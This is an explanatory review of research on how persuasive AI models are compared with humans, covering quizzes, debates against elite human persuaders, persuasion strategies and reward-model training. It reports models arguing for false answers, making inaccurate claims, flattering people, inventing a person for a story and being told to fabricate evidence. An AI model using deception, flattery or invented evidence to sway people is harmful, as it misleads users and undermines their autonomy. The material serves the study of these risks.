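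DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude did but was less persuasive. Compliance with DeepSeek was 62.6%, compared with 67.2% for Claude and 59.3% for humans on the same kinds of question, and DeepSeek's difference from humans was not significant. Its lead over humans was 6.5 points when arguing for wrong answers, which was significant, and 2.1 points when arguing for right answers, which was not. But humans already reached 90% compliance when arguing for right answers, which left little room for a larger lead, so this is again poor evidence of a special skill at deceiving.

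The mediation analysis still estimated that maximizers had a positive effect of 1.6 points for DeepSeek. If so, something else about DeepSeek's messages must have made them less persuasive, since DeepSeek had no overall lead. The analysis put this unexplained effect at −4.6 points but did not identify its cause. Its figures also need some caution, because it put DeepSeek's total effect slightly below zero, while the simple averages put DeepSeek 3.2 points ahead. A simpler reading is that the number of maximizers is a poor predictor of how persuasive a model is.

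### A lead that shrinks with each question

Human persuaders did as well at the end of the quiz as at the beginning. Claude started about 13 points ahead, but its lead shrank by about 1 point per question, which would leave it about 4 points ahead by the tenth. DeepSeek started about 7 points ahead and lost 0.8 points per question, so its lead was gone by the end.

When Claude argued for wrong answers, compliance fell by 1.6 percentage points per question, compared with 0.5 points when it argued for right ones. The smaller decline could be due to chance. The ceiling complicates this comparison too. The odds of compliance fell by about 6% per question for wrong answers and 4% for right ones, so the two declines are closer in odds than in percentage points.

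Schoenegger and colleagues also measured compliance after a quiz taker had apparently seen through the persuader, meaning that the persuader had argued for the wrong answer and the quiz taker had remained at least 80% confident in the right one. Compliance with Claude was 60.5% after such an experience and 72.6% otherwise. The lower figure is about the same as for the human persuaders. With DeepSeek, compliance fell from 67.0% to 57.4%. With human persuaders, it barely differed (60.0% and 59.1%).

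Differences in knowledge, rather than trust, could explain some of this drop, because people who know more spot more false claims and also go along with fewer of them later. But that would produce the same drop with human persuaders, and there wasn't one.

Quiz takers may also have grown tired of the AI's style, or learned to recognise it as a sales technique. Another Claude model, acting as judge, counted an average of 5.3 repeated rhetorical or grammatical patterns in each quiz taker's conversations with Claude, and 3.1 in those with humans. But Claude wrote five times as much, so the judge had far more text in which to find patterns. Merely suspecting that a persuader is an AI doesn't seem to be enough to reduce compliance. Quiz takers who wrongly believed that their human persuader was an AI did not become less compliant with false arguments, although there were too few of them to rule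 out a modest decline.

### When people learn to distrust an adviser

In the quiz, researchers could only observe who happened to catch the AI. Jones and colleagues instead randomly assigned how reliable an AI adviser would be. In one of their experiments, students discussed five questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for the right answer on either all of the first four or none of them. On the fifth, it tried to talk each student out of a correct answer they were very sure of. Half the students were told the right answer after each conversation, and the others got no feedback.

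Among students who got feedback, GPT-4.5 succeeded 67% of the time after arguing for four right answers and 21% after arguing for four wrong ones. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. When nobody confirmed that the four arguments were false, students were no warier of the next one, even though they had often resisted the earlier ones.

In the quiz, by contrast, compliance fell even though nobody got the answers until the end. One likely reason for the difference is that the quiz questions were easier. People working alone got 70% of them right, compared with about half of the reasoning questions, so quiz takers could more often check the AI against their own knowledge. For example, most people know that Darwin sailed on the *Beagle*, so they would notice if the AI denied it. The quiz also had twice as many questions and far more participants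 per group, so it could detect a gradual decline that a shorter, smaller experiment would miss.

The two studies agree on how people treat human persuaders. When Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave feedback throughout, GPT-5 succeeded on the last question 90% of the time after a perfect record and 55% after being right half the time. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%. People may expect a machine to be more consistent than a person, so they may give its record more weight. Human advisers may also have gained little from being right because they explained even correct answers badly.

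The AI was more persuasive even before it had a track record. The first time an adviser disagreed with them, people switched to GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and to a human's 50% of the time. They may have trusted GPT-5 more because they recognised it as a machine, but its messages were also about four times as long as the humans', so the text explanation predicts the same early advantage.

Losing trust in an adviser differs from suspecting its motives. In an earlier experiment with feedback, Jones and colleagues asked students who had seen an AI be wrong four times in a row whether it had made mistakes or had been told to mislead them. On scales from 1 to 7, the students rated mistakes at 5.7 and deliberate deception at 5.9. They had noticed that the advice was bad but couldn't tell whether that was intentional.

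An AI's persuasive effect may not fade in this way when it argues for the truth. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people talked over four weeks with a persuasive chatbot that corrected their mistakes about news. Its effect during the conversations may even have grown, but people got worse at judging new items without it.

Ordinary use over months is harder to study. The eight-week experiment on basic income by Velez and colleagues can't show whether a covert persuader becomes less persuasive with repetition, because people assigned to the stealthy chatbot had an average of only 1.2 conversations in which it argued its side. More than half had none.

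## Champion debaters against AI at full and at human speed

The human persuaders in the quiz were ordinary people with no time to prepare, so Claude's lead might only mean that amateurs argue badly. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against much stronger opponents. They released the paper in June 2026 and revised it in November under the title *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of its four studies, persuaders tried to change political opinions, and in the fourth they asked for charitable donations.

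Each persuadee first rated their agreement with one of ten policies for the UK, such as keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age or returning the Parthenon Marbles. Software then randomly matched them with an AI or a human persuader who was online. The two took turns typing, and the persuadee could leave after two turns or continue for up to ten. A typical conversation lasted seven turns and 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell persuadees whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

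The AI persuaders were six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All received the same instruction to persuade by providing information, the approach that had worked best in an earlier study.

### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

The AI's weakest opponents were 132 online workers chosen to resemble the UK population. They earned £12 an hour, and the most persuasive tenth got a £10 bonus, much as in the quiz. To find better amateurs, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a four-round tournament in which 1,154 online workers held 9,475 conversations over three weeks. Of the best tenth, 87 then faced the AI.

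The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policies they could argue for most persuasively, and every other group then had to use the same ones. They also had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research.

The 19 canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. They got the policies a week in advance. In every group except the random laypeople, the four best persuaders won between £250 and £1,000. The tournament winners and the debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which averaged about £8 and depended on how well they did relative to the AI.

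| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All four leads were statistically significant. The canvassers did slightly worse than the tournament winners despite their experience, perhaps because they are used to talking to people rather than typing. The experiments can't show how they would have done face to face.

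Group averages could hide a few individuals who can match AI, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each persuader in the first two studies. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's. But most persuaders had few conversations (about eight for each random layperson), and the method allows for luck by pulling extreme results towards the group average, which can also hide real talent. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. Chance alone would have produced about 16 if every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI.

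AI was ahead on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed to the policy and 3.7 among those who already leaned towards it, who had less room to move. It was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4).

### Coaching the debaters

Forty-three of the debaters returned for Study 2, which consisted of two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could see how far each of their own conversations had moved the persuadee, and look up what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

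After coaching, the debaters' messages were about 10 words longer, and they made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation, up from about 3 to 4.6. But their effect on opinions rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. AI still led by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 before coaching, calculated the same way. The table's figure of 4.6 points is lower than 6.0 because it pools the results of all three studies.

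### Holding AI to human length and speed

In Study 1, the debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and sent them almost instantly. Over seven replies, the AI wrote about 2,000 words and a debater fewer than 400. Coaching could not bring the debaters close to the AI's throughput, the amount of text a persuader can produce in a given time.

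Hackenburg and colleagues therefore slowed down some of the AI. The capped AI had to write messages averaging 51 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. The software varied the wait from message to message, as a person's would.

Length was harder to control, because language models follow word limits only loosely. Some models kept writing too much and others too little. The researchers corrected for this by giving each model a new target every day:

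target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

*E* is the debaters' average message length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of planned conversations already completed. Suppose the debaters average 51 words and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. If it averages 45 words for the remaining 60%, its overall average will be 51. The model may miss that target, so the software recalculated it each day. This method matches the average length of AI and human messages, but individual AI messages could still be longer or shorter than a debater's.

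Capping the AI at human speed removed its whole lead over coached debaters. The difference between the capped AI and the debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI did 4.2 points better without the cap than with it.

Linch describes Study 2 as adding boosts for the humans and handicaps for the AI until the two matched. That is fair as an account of how AI would do against people in practice, since nobody using a chatbot to persuade would make it wait a minute and a half between short replies. But the handicaps help show where the AI's lead comes from. The capped models had the same training and the same aim of persuading, yet they no longer beat the debaters. Manipulative tactics could still have contributed to the lead if they depend on longer replies, for instance to fit in several doubtful statistics at once.

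The result also applies only to very good human persuaders. AI limited to human speed argued about as well as champion debaters, and it moved opinions by roughly 10 points, about twice as much as randomly chosen laypeople did. The two figures come from different studies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that speed accounts for only about half of AI's lead over ordinary people.

### Counting the claims

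Hackenburg and colleagues think that throughput helps because it allows AI to make more factual claims. They used software to extract every fact-checkable claim from the persuaders' messages and check it by searching the web. AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the cap. Its messages were more than 80% shorter under the cap, so it seems to have made more claims per word.

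They then compared the average number of claims with the average effect on opinions in 13 conditions, each with a different group of human persuaders or a different version of the AI. They put claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. A straight line accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect between conditions (R² = 0.89). The fit was about as good among the human groups alone and among the AI versions alone.

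The number of claims also seemed to account for the difference between AI and people. When Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for it, people shifted persuadees' final opinions 0.9 points less than AI did with the capped conversations excluded, and 1.4 points more with them included. Neither difference was statistically significant.

In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, from December 2025, the researcher Jillian Fisher called it an open question why facts make chatbots more persuasive but not people. She suspected that people see other humans as more fallible than machines. The debate experiments suggest that facts may help people too, but they included only a handful of human groups, and the groups that made more claims also tended to be more skilled, better prepared and better paid.

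AI used maximizers less often than the humans did, but the claims account has some support, including from the persuadees' own ratings. The cap lowered by almost 12 points each, on a 100-point scale, their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned. Their ratings of how well their partner understood them and how much they had enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much. But people who read far less text will report learning less even if learning isn't what changes their minds.

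### What the claim count can't show

An R² of 0.89 across 13 averages doesn't mean that claims explain 89% of why people change their minds. Averaging removes most of the differences between people and between conversations, so the link could be much weaker within any one condition. The conditions also differed in many other ways. Persuaders who made more claims generally wrote more words, and AI persuaders also wrote much faster. Almost anything AI does far more than people do would also correlate with its larger effect.

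The finding that the gap disappears in the statistical model has a similar weakness. At full speed, AI made about eight times as many claims as even the coached debaters, so the model has few comparable conversations from which to estimate what would happen if a person and an AI made the same number of claims. It relies heavily on the assumption that a straight line on the logarithmic scale is right.

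The capped AI helps to test that assumption. Removing the cap roughly tripled the number of claims and added 4.2 points. The debaters didn't add many claims after coaching, and if every tripling adds 4.2 points, their extra claims should have added about 1.6. They gained 1.0 (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the disappointing result of coaching is consistent with the claims account.

The tie between capped AI and the coached debaters is harder to explain. The AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the debaters fewer than 5. By the same arithmetic, capped AI should have won by more than 3 points, which is well outside the confidence interval. A flatter line would predict a smaller win, but the number of claims still can't be the only thing that matters. The debaters apparently got more out of each claim or had some other strength that made up for having fewer. They may have chosen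 their facts better, or people may have found them more engaging.

The AI had instructions to persuade with information, so it was likely to make many claims. An AI told to tell moving stories might have persuaded for different reasons, so the experiments only show how AI wins when it is told to use facts.

Claim counts are also hard to compare between studies. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion prompt as *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, on some of the same issues, but found 2.01 claims per AI message, compared with 0.70 in the earlier study, most likely because it used a newer model. Its median conversation contained 7 claims, far fewer than the 37 in the debates. Its messages may have been shorter, or the software may have split sentences into claims differently. A figure like 37 is therefore more useful for comparing persuaders within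 one study than for estimating how many facts it generally takes to change someone's mind.

### Fewer claims without a slower reply

The cap changed the length, content and speed of the messages at once. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed length and content without slowing the AI down. GPT-4 tried to persuade Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to abandon it. There were no human persuaders, so the experiment addresses why AI persuades but not why it persuades better than people do.

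The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. In another condition, GPT-4 had to keep its replies as short as it could while still being persuasive. This cut the average per conversation from 1,226 words and 26.2 claims to 588 words and 17.7 claims. Belief fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than with the longer replies, though the difference could be due to chance.

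This result is compatible with the idea that more claims persuade better, because the experiment on conspiracies could reliably detect only differences of 6 points or more. If tripling the number of claims adds about 4 points, as in the debates, then removing a third of them should reduce persuasion by only about 1.5 points, which is just inside the range that Costello and colleagues considered plausible. Still, the conspiracy experiment doesn't support the idea that volume alone matters.

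Taking away the facts had a much clearer effect. When GPT-4 was told to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. It still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, and made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with an average of about 13 in the other conditions. Costello and colleagues note that the instruction removed facts, sources and precision, among other things, so the effect can't be attributed to any one of them with certainty. Their results fit the idea that people need the right counterevidence, and that beyond a certain point more of it adds little.

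The psychologist Stafford reaches a similar view in *Language models are persuasive*, drawing on the 2025 study of political persuasion. He argues that models have no "Words of Power" and persuade as anyone else does, by citing evidence and making arguments. This explanation is reassuring when the claims are true, but less so if people are impressed by the number of claims without being able to judge them.

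### Why more claims might persuade

There are three main reasons why making more claims might change more minds:

- **Better coverage.** With 37 claims, there is a good chance that at least one is new to the persuadee or answers the objection they care about most.
- **An impression of expertise.** People may take a long list of facts as a sign that the speaker knows the subject or has a strong case, without weighing each one.
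- **Overload.** A reader who faces several claims at once may not have the time or energy to question them all.

If claims persuade by giving people relevant evidence, they should move careful thinkers at least as much as others, but less if they persuade by impressing or overwhelming people.

The evidence on this is mixed. Using data from their earlier conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues found that people who were more willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence changed their minds more, though they measured this trait about 12 days after the conversation. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy thinking hard were the best at resisting advisers on reasoning questions. These findings may be compatible, because the AI in the conspiracy experiment generally argued against false beliefs, while the advisers often argued for wrong answers. People who pay attention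 to arguments should be easier to persuade with good ones and harder to persuade with bad ones. But the two studies measured different traits, so this is only a possible explanation.

Jones and colleagues also found that the strategy most closely associated with an adviser's success was flattery, which a count of claims would miss. This is a correlation, and an adviser may find it easier to flatter someone who is already starting to agree. Still, facts may matter less in a short argument about a logic puzzle than in a long one about policy.

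### Less time to object, and a more human partner

The cap may also have made AI less persuasive by giving people more time to think of objections, whatever the number of claims. Seven waits of 92 seconds for short replies come to almost 11 minutes. At full speed, the AI's next reply arrived as soon as people had sent their own. Persuadees could take as long as they liked over their own replies at either speed, but paid participants have little reason to linger.

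Fast replies can't fully explain AI persuasion. In a second experiment by Costello and colleagues, a single AI message about the participant's conspiracy theory had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Participants could read the message at their own pace, and the AI couldn't wear them down by answering one objection after another.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by testing the AI with long and short messages, each at fast and slow speeds. If waiting matters, the slow AI would do worse even with long messages. If claims matter, long messages would do better at either speed. The debate experiments tested only long messages at the fast speed and short messages at the slow speed.

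The cap changed the text, but it may also have changed how persuadees saw the speaker. They rated the capped AI 7.5 points more human-like than the uncapped one. If the speaker explanation is right, an AI that seems more human should lose some of the benefit of seeming to have no motive.

The researchers did not tell persuadees who was speaking, so an announcement that the partner was an AI can't have caused the AI's lead. But people could still guess, since hardly anyone can write 294 words in under a second and most people in the quiz had recognised Claude from much shorter messages. The debates therefore rule out an effect of the label but not of what persuadees believed, and persuadees may have counterargued less with a partner they took for a machine. For this to explain the cap's result, though, a 7.5-point rise in human-likeness would have to make AI about 4 points less persuasive.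 That seems a lot, especially since people in the quiz were no more compliant with human partners they took for AI.

One experiment by Jones and colleagues gives another reason to think that the text matters. An AI adviser either discussed a question with people or only briefly told them which answer was correct. The discussions were substantially more persuasive. People knew in both cases that the advice came from an AI, so any trust they had in it was not enough to make a bare assertion as convincing as an argument.

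### True and false claims

If people changed their minds because they weighed the evidence well, true claims should persuade better than false ones. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues also counted only the claims their software had judged accurate. This count predicted persuasion less well than the count of all claims, so the inaccurate claims seem to have helped too. This suggests that participants often couldn't tell them apart from the accurate ones.

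Measurement error may explain at least part of this, which would be less worrying. Software that checks claims by searching the web makes mistakes, and each mistake makes the count of accurate claims a slightly worse measure. The total count avoids that problem, so it might predict persuasion better even if false claims persuaded less than accurate ones. But the AI models varied widely in accuracy, with some making a larger share of accurate claims than the human persuaders and others a much smaller share. If persuadees had been good at spotting errors, the less accurate models should have persuaded less, and the total number of claims should not have predicted the models' effects so well.

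It is hard to see how persuadees could have done better, since checking the claims made in a 14-minute chat about the cost of the monarchy or of welfare benefits would have meant stopping to look up dozens of figures. Jones and colleagues found that even on questions with a definite right answer, advisers did better with the truth than with falsehoods only when people were very confident in their own answer. People who weren't sure had little to check the argument against. This fits AI's somewhat larger lead in the debates among those who knew less about the issue, though such people would also be easier to persuade with true information.

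A model's accuracy affects whether AI's lead counts as manipulation, because the same instruction to provide information can produce rational persuasion or misrepresentation. A false statistic that a model gives by mistake may mislead a reader as badly as a lie, but it isn't deliberate manipulation.

### Months later

Most of the opinion change did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with persuadees 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Any lead over human persuaders must have shrunk too, because it could exceed 1.9 points only if the humans had ended up pushing people away from the position they argued for.

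Costello and colleagues' original experiments found much more durable effects: people's belief in their conspiracy theory was still lower two months after the conversation, with little sign of fading. That follow-up came much sooner, though, so the effects might have faded later. The kind of belief may also matter. Someone who learns why a piece of evidence for a conspiracy is wrong may have no reason to believe it again, whereas someone persuaded in one chat to favour a higher pension age will keep hearing arguments against it from politicians, newspapers and friends.

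## Telling or training a model to use a persuasive strategy

In the debate experiments, every AI had instructions to persuade by providing information. That choice comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), which compared eight persuasive strategies and trained models to persuade. If AI persuades by manipulating people, strategies that appeal to their feelings, loyalties or personal circumstances should be more persuasive than plain facts.

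The researchers ran three studies in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. They report 76,977 participants, but only about 42,000 individuals took part, some of them in more than one study. Each participant rated a political position, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public, and then chatted with a model that argued for it. The studies covered 707 positions and 19 models, from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were then among the most advanced. The control group mostly chatted about harmless subjects such as cats and dogs.

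GPT-4o then extracted the 466,769 fact-checkable claims the models had made in more than 91,000 conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search looked up each claim and scored its accuracy from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers also scored 198 of the messages, and the average of their scores had a correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

The study had no human persuaders, so it can show what makes one AI more persuasive than another, but only indirectly why AI persuades better than people.

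### Eight instructions compared

The researchers told every model to persuade the participant without revealing this goal. They also gave it one of eight strategies, chosen at random. This table compares each strategy with the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The claim counts come from the third study, which used the newest models.

| Strategy | What the model had to do | Effect compared with the basic instruction (points) | Claims per conversation |
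|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present new facts, figures and research | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Choose freely among the other strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that similar or respected people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell moving personal stories | −0.02 | 6.9 |
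| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the person's own moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask and listen first, and argue only later | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The basic instruction moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the information instruction moved them by 10.6, or 27% more. Norms and storytelling made no detectable difference, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than no strategy.

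Deep canvassing came last, although it has worked well for human campaigners on doorsteps. This may be because a typical conversation lasted seven turns, so a model that spent several of them listening had few left for arguments. People may also feel less understood by a machine than by a visitor who takes the trouble to ask. The researchers stress that their results apply only to these strategies as AI carried them out.

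For the storytelling strategy, the model was told to begin with a story about "someone you spoke to recently ONLINE". A chatbot has no such person to describe, so it would have had to invent one. Although the strategy therefore involved a small deception, it persuaded no better than the basic instruction.

The mixed strategy was also less persuasive than facts alone, even though it described the information strategy along with the others and let the model use whichever seemed most persuasive. With only the basic instruction, the models in the third study made about four claims per conversation, though making five times as many would have been more persuasive. Models don't seem to select the most persuasive approach on their own.

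Strategies that produced more claims generally persuaded more. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight strategies the 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. On average, each additional claim went with an extra 0.30 points of opinion change. The norms strategy was an exception. In the third study, models using it made almost as many claims as models using debate, and about three times as many as models given the basic instruction, but they moved opinions 0.9 points less than the models given the basic instruction. This may be because evidence that other people support a policy is less convincing than evidence about the policy itself.

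### Choosing the reply most likely to persuade

The researchers also tried two kinds of post-training for persuasion. In the simpler one, they trained two open models from Meta's Llama family to imitate about 9,000 conversations from the first study. They chose conversations in which people had changed their minds more than their initial views and backgrounds would predict. This training added only 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance.

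The more successful method used a reward model, which is a second model that scores the first one's replies. It worked like this:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 persuasive conversations from the first study, along with each person's ratings before and after.
2. They cut every conversation into fragments: the first turn, the first two turns, the first three, and so on.
3. They trained GPT-4o to read a fragment and predict how far the person would have moved by the end of the whole conversation. It also practised related predictions, such as what the person would write next, to stop it from learning quirks of the training data.
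4. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted 12 replies to each message from the participant (20 in the third study). The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

This did not change the persuading model. It produced the same kinds of replies as before, and the reward model filtered them.

The figure of 51% comes from the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It moved opinions by 5.9 points without the filter and 9.0 points with it, slightly more than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest equipment could therefore make a small free model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one. The larger Llama model improved by 28%, but the commercial models gained an average of only 0.6 points on top of 9.8, or about 6%. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' drafts may be too similar for choosing among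 them to help much.

OpenAI's post-training made a bigger difference to GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be about the same size. By comparison, the study estimates that using ten times as much computation to train a model adds about 1.6 points. OpenAI has not published what it changed, so the gain may have been a side effect of training the model to do something else, such as give more detailed answers.

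The reward model also increased the number of claims, which the researchers take as further evidence that persuasion comes from information. But the filtered Llama models made only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would add about 0.35 points, while the actual gain was 2.3 points. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something other than the number of claims. The reward model may have selected for qualities that a count of claims would not reveal. The facts may have been more relevant, since participants said they had learned more from the filtered replies, and the replies may also have flattered people or played on their worries.

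### More persuasion, less accuracy

Overall, the fact-checking software rated 81% of the claims as accurate, meaning that they scored above 50 out of 100. But the share fell when the models had instructions to use information. These are the results for the four models in the third study:

| Model | Instruction | Effect (points) | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Other strategies | 8.5 | 2.9 | 90% |
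| | Information | 10.4 | 10.9 | 84% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | Other strategies | 11.8 | 9.4 | 78% |
| | Information | 15.4 | 27.8 | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | Other strategies | 10.5 | 8.3 | 82% |
| | Information | 15.5 | 22.3 | 72% |
| Grok-3 | Other strategies | 9.0 | 13.0 | 73% |
| | Information | 11.8 | 35.3 | 45% |

Every model became more persuasive and less accurate. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because GPT-4.5 was only 56% accurate with the same information instruction in the second study. But persuasiveness and accuracy changed in the same directions in that study.

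Filtering by the reward model also lowered accuracy in the Llama models, but only by 2.2 percentage points. Imitation training raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not make the models more persuasive. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower than the older version's.

To estimate AI's maximum persuasive effect, the researchers used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations whose combination of AI model, strategy and training should be most persuasive. People's opinions moved by 15.9 points in those conversations, compared with an average of 9.4. The AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% on average. Inaccurate claims therefore rose from about one per conversation to nearly seven, and accurate claims rose from roughly 5 to 16, so either kind could have produced the additional persuasion.

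One experiment within the second study tried to test whether lying itself makes a model more persuasive. The researchers told the larger Llama model to play an "unscrupulous canvasser" and make up evidence whenever a lie would work better than the truth. It was 0.7 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information instruction, a difference that could be due to chance. But the share of accurate claims fell by only 2.5 percentage points, which is surprisingly little. If the model hardly lied more than usual, we can't learn much from the experiment about how well lies work.

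The researchers also tested statistically, across all the conditions, whether inaccurate claims were associated with more persuasion when the total number of claims stayed the same. They found no such association in any of the studies. In the third study, an additional accurate claim was associated with about 0.31 points more opinion change, and an additional inaccurate one with almost no additional change. For example, Grok-3 with the information instruction made the most claims but had the lowest share of accurate ones, and it was much less persuasive than GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o.

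This seems to conflict with the debate experiments, in which the count of all claims predicted persuasion better than the count of accurate ones. Both analyses compare whole conditions, so neither can show how a false claim affects the person who reads it. A model that makes many mistakes may also persuade poorly for other reasons, such as clumsy writing.

### Tailoring the message to the person

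Tailoring is the clearest case of a strategy aimed at an individual. A persuader who knows someone's age, job and politics can choose the argument that person will find hardest to resist, and a manipulative persuader can use the same details to look for weaknesses.

The best-known evidence that AI does this well is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, by Salvi and colleagues. In their experiment, 900 people each debated either another participant or GPT-4 on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each debater argued an assigned side and had about ten minutes for an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. Some opponents, human and AI, received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

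GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human opponent who had none. If we paired one debate against each and set aside ties, GPT-4 would produce greater agreement in 1.81 / (1 + 1.81), or 64.4%, of the pairs. Without personal data, its odds were 22% higher than a human's, which corresponds to about 55% of untied pairs. That difference could easily be due to chance. Human debaters did no better with the data than without it, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to think about how to use it.

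This is only weak evidence that tailoring gave GPT-4 its whole advantage. Each of the two AI groups had only 150 debates, and the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without data was only just significant (*p* = 0.04), so the true benefit of the data could be much smaller than the estimate.

It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the data. Its tailored and untailored arguments were almost the same on the measured features, such as length, pronouns, readability and analytical language. GPT-4 may have chosen different arguments when it had the data, which word counts wouldn't show. Length can't explain GPT-4's lead, because people wrote more than it did.

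The debates also offer some support for the speaker explanation. Participants who thought they had faced an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's position. They may have found it easier to concede when they didn't think they were losing to a person. Or they may have taken a well-argued case as a sign of AI, in which case the argument persuaded them and they formed their belief about the speaker afterwards. When Salvi and colleagues controlled for what participants believed, GPT-4 with personal data kept most of its lead.

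*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no benefit from tailoring arguments to people. In May 2024, GPT-4 tried to move 1,862 Americans away from their views on immigration and 1,819 away from their views on how teachers should handle their own political views in the classroom. Each participant read a general message, read a message written for someone with their traits and beliefs, had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case, or had a six-turn "motivational interview". In the interview, GPT-4 asked questions meant to help people find their own reasons to change their minds.

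Most of these moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the general message. The interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no significant effect. This fits the poor results of deep canvassing, which also relies on questions and listening.

Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a smaller effect of tailoring. *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, with its much larger sample, found such an effect. The AI had an effect of 8.5 points without personal information, and giving it that information added 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). The researchers tried putting the information in the instructions, training on tailored conversations and using a reward model that was given the information, and none of these methods added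 more than 1 point.

This is probably the best available estimate of the effect of this kind of tailoring. The comparison measures the benefit of knowing things about people in advance. It doesn't show that paying attention to them is useless, because even an AI without personal data could read what they wrote and respond to it. A more private fact, such as a recent bereavement or debt, might also be more useful to a persuader than age or political party.

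The two studies disagree about whether a conversation persuades better than a single message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, chats beat a 200-word message by 2.9 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 points with GPT-4.5. One likely reason for the disagreement is that these chats lasted nine minutes on average, while Argyle and colleagues' participants spent a few minutes at most. Argyle and colleagues also found that GPT-4 made much the same arguments in every format. If a chat persuades mainly because it has room for more arguments, a short chat that repeats a message's arguments shouldn't persuade much better than the message.

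The extra effect of chatting didn't last either. One month later, people who had chatted with GPT-4o were still 3.2 points from the control group, compared with 3.0 points for people who had read its single message.

### Tactics in election conversations

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuasion on choices that people are usually less willing to change. The four experiments covered the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. Three to five rounds of conversation shifted people's support by more than political advertising usually does, and about a third of the shift remained over a month later.

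Politeness, fact-based arguments, and replies that responded to the individual were associated with more persuasion. Negative remarks and attempts to make people angry were not. According to Nature Asia (2025), evidence and policy arguments also persuaded more than talk about a candidate's personality.

These are mostly correlations. In comments published with the paper by Lin and colleagues, a referee objected that observing which tactics an AI used can't show which of them worked. A model may well be more polite to someone it is already persuading. The referee wanted an experiment that assigned strategies at random, as *The Levers of Political Persuasion* did. Both studies link the use of facts to persuasion, so the objection weakens that finding less than the one about politeness. The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues also suggest that facts matter, since GPT-4 lost most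 of its effect when it had to argue without evidence.

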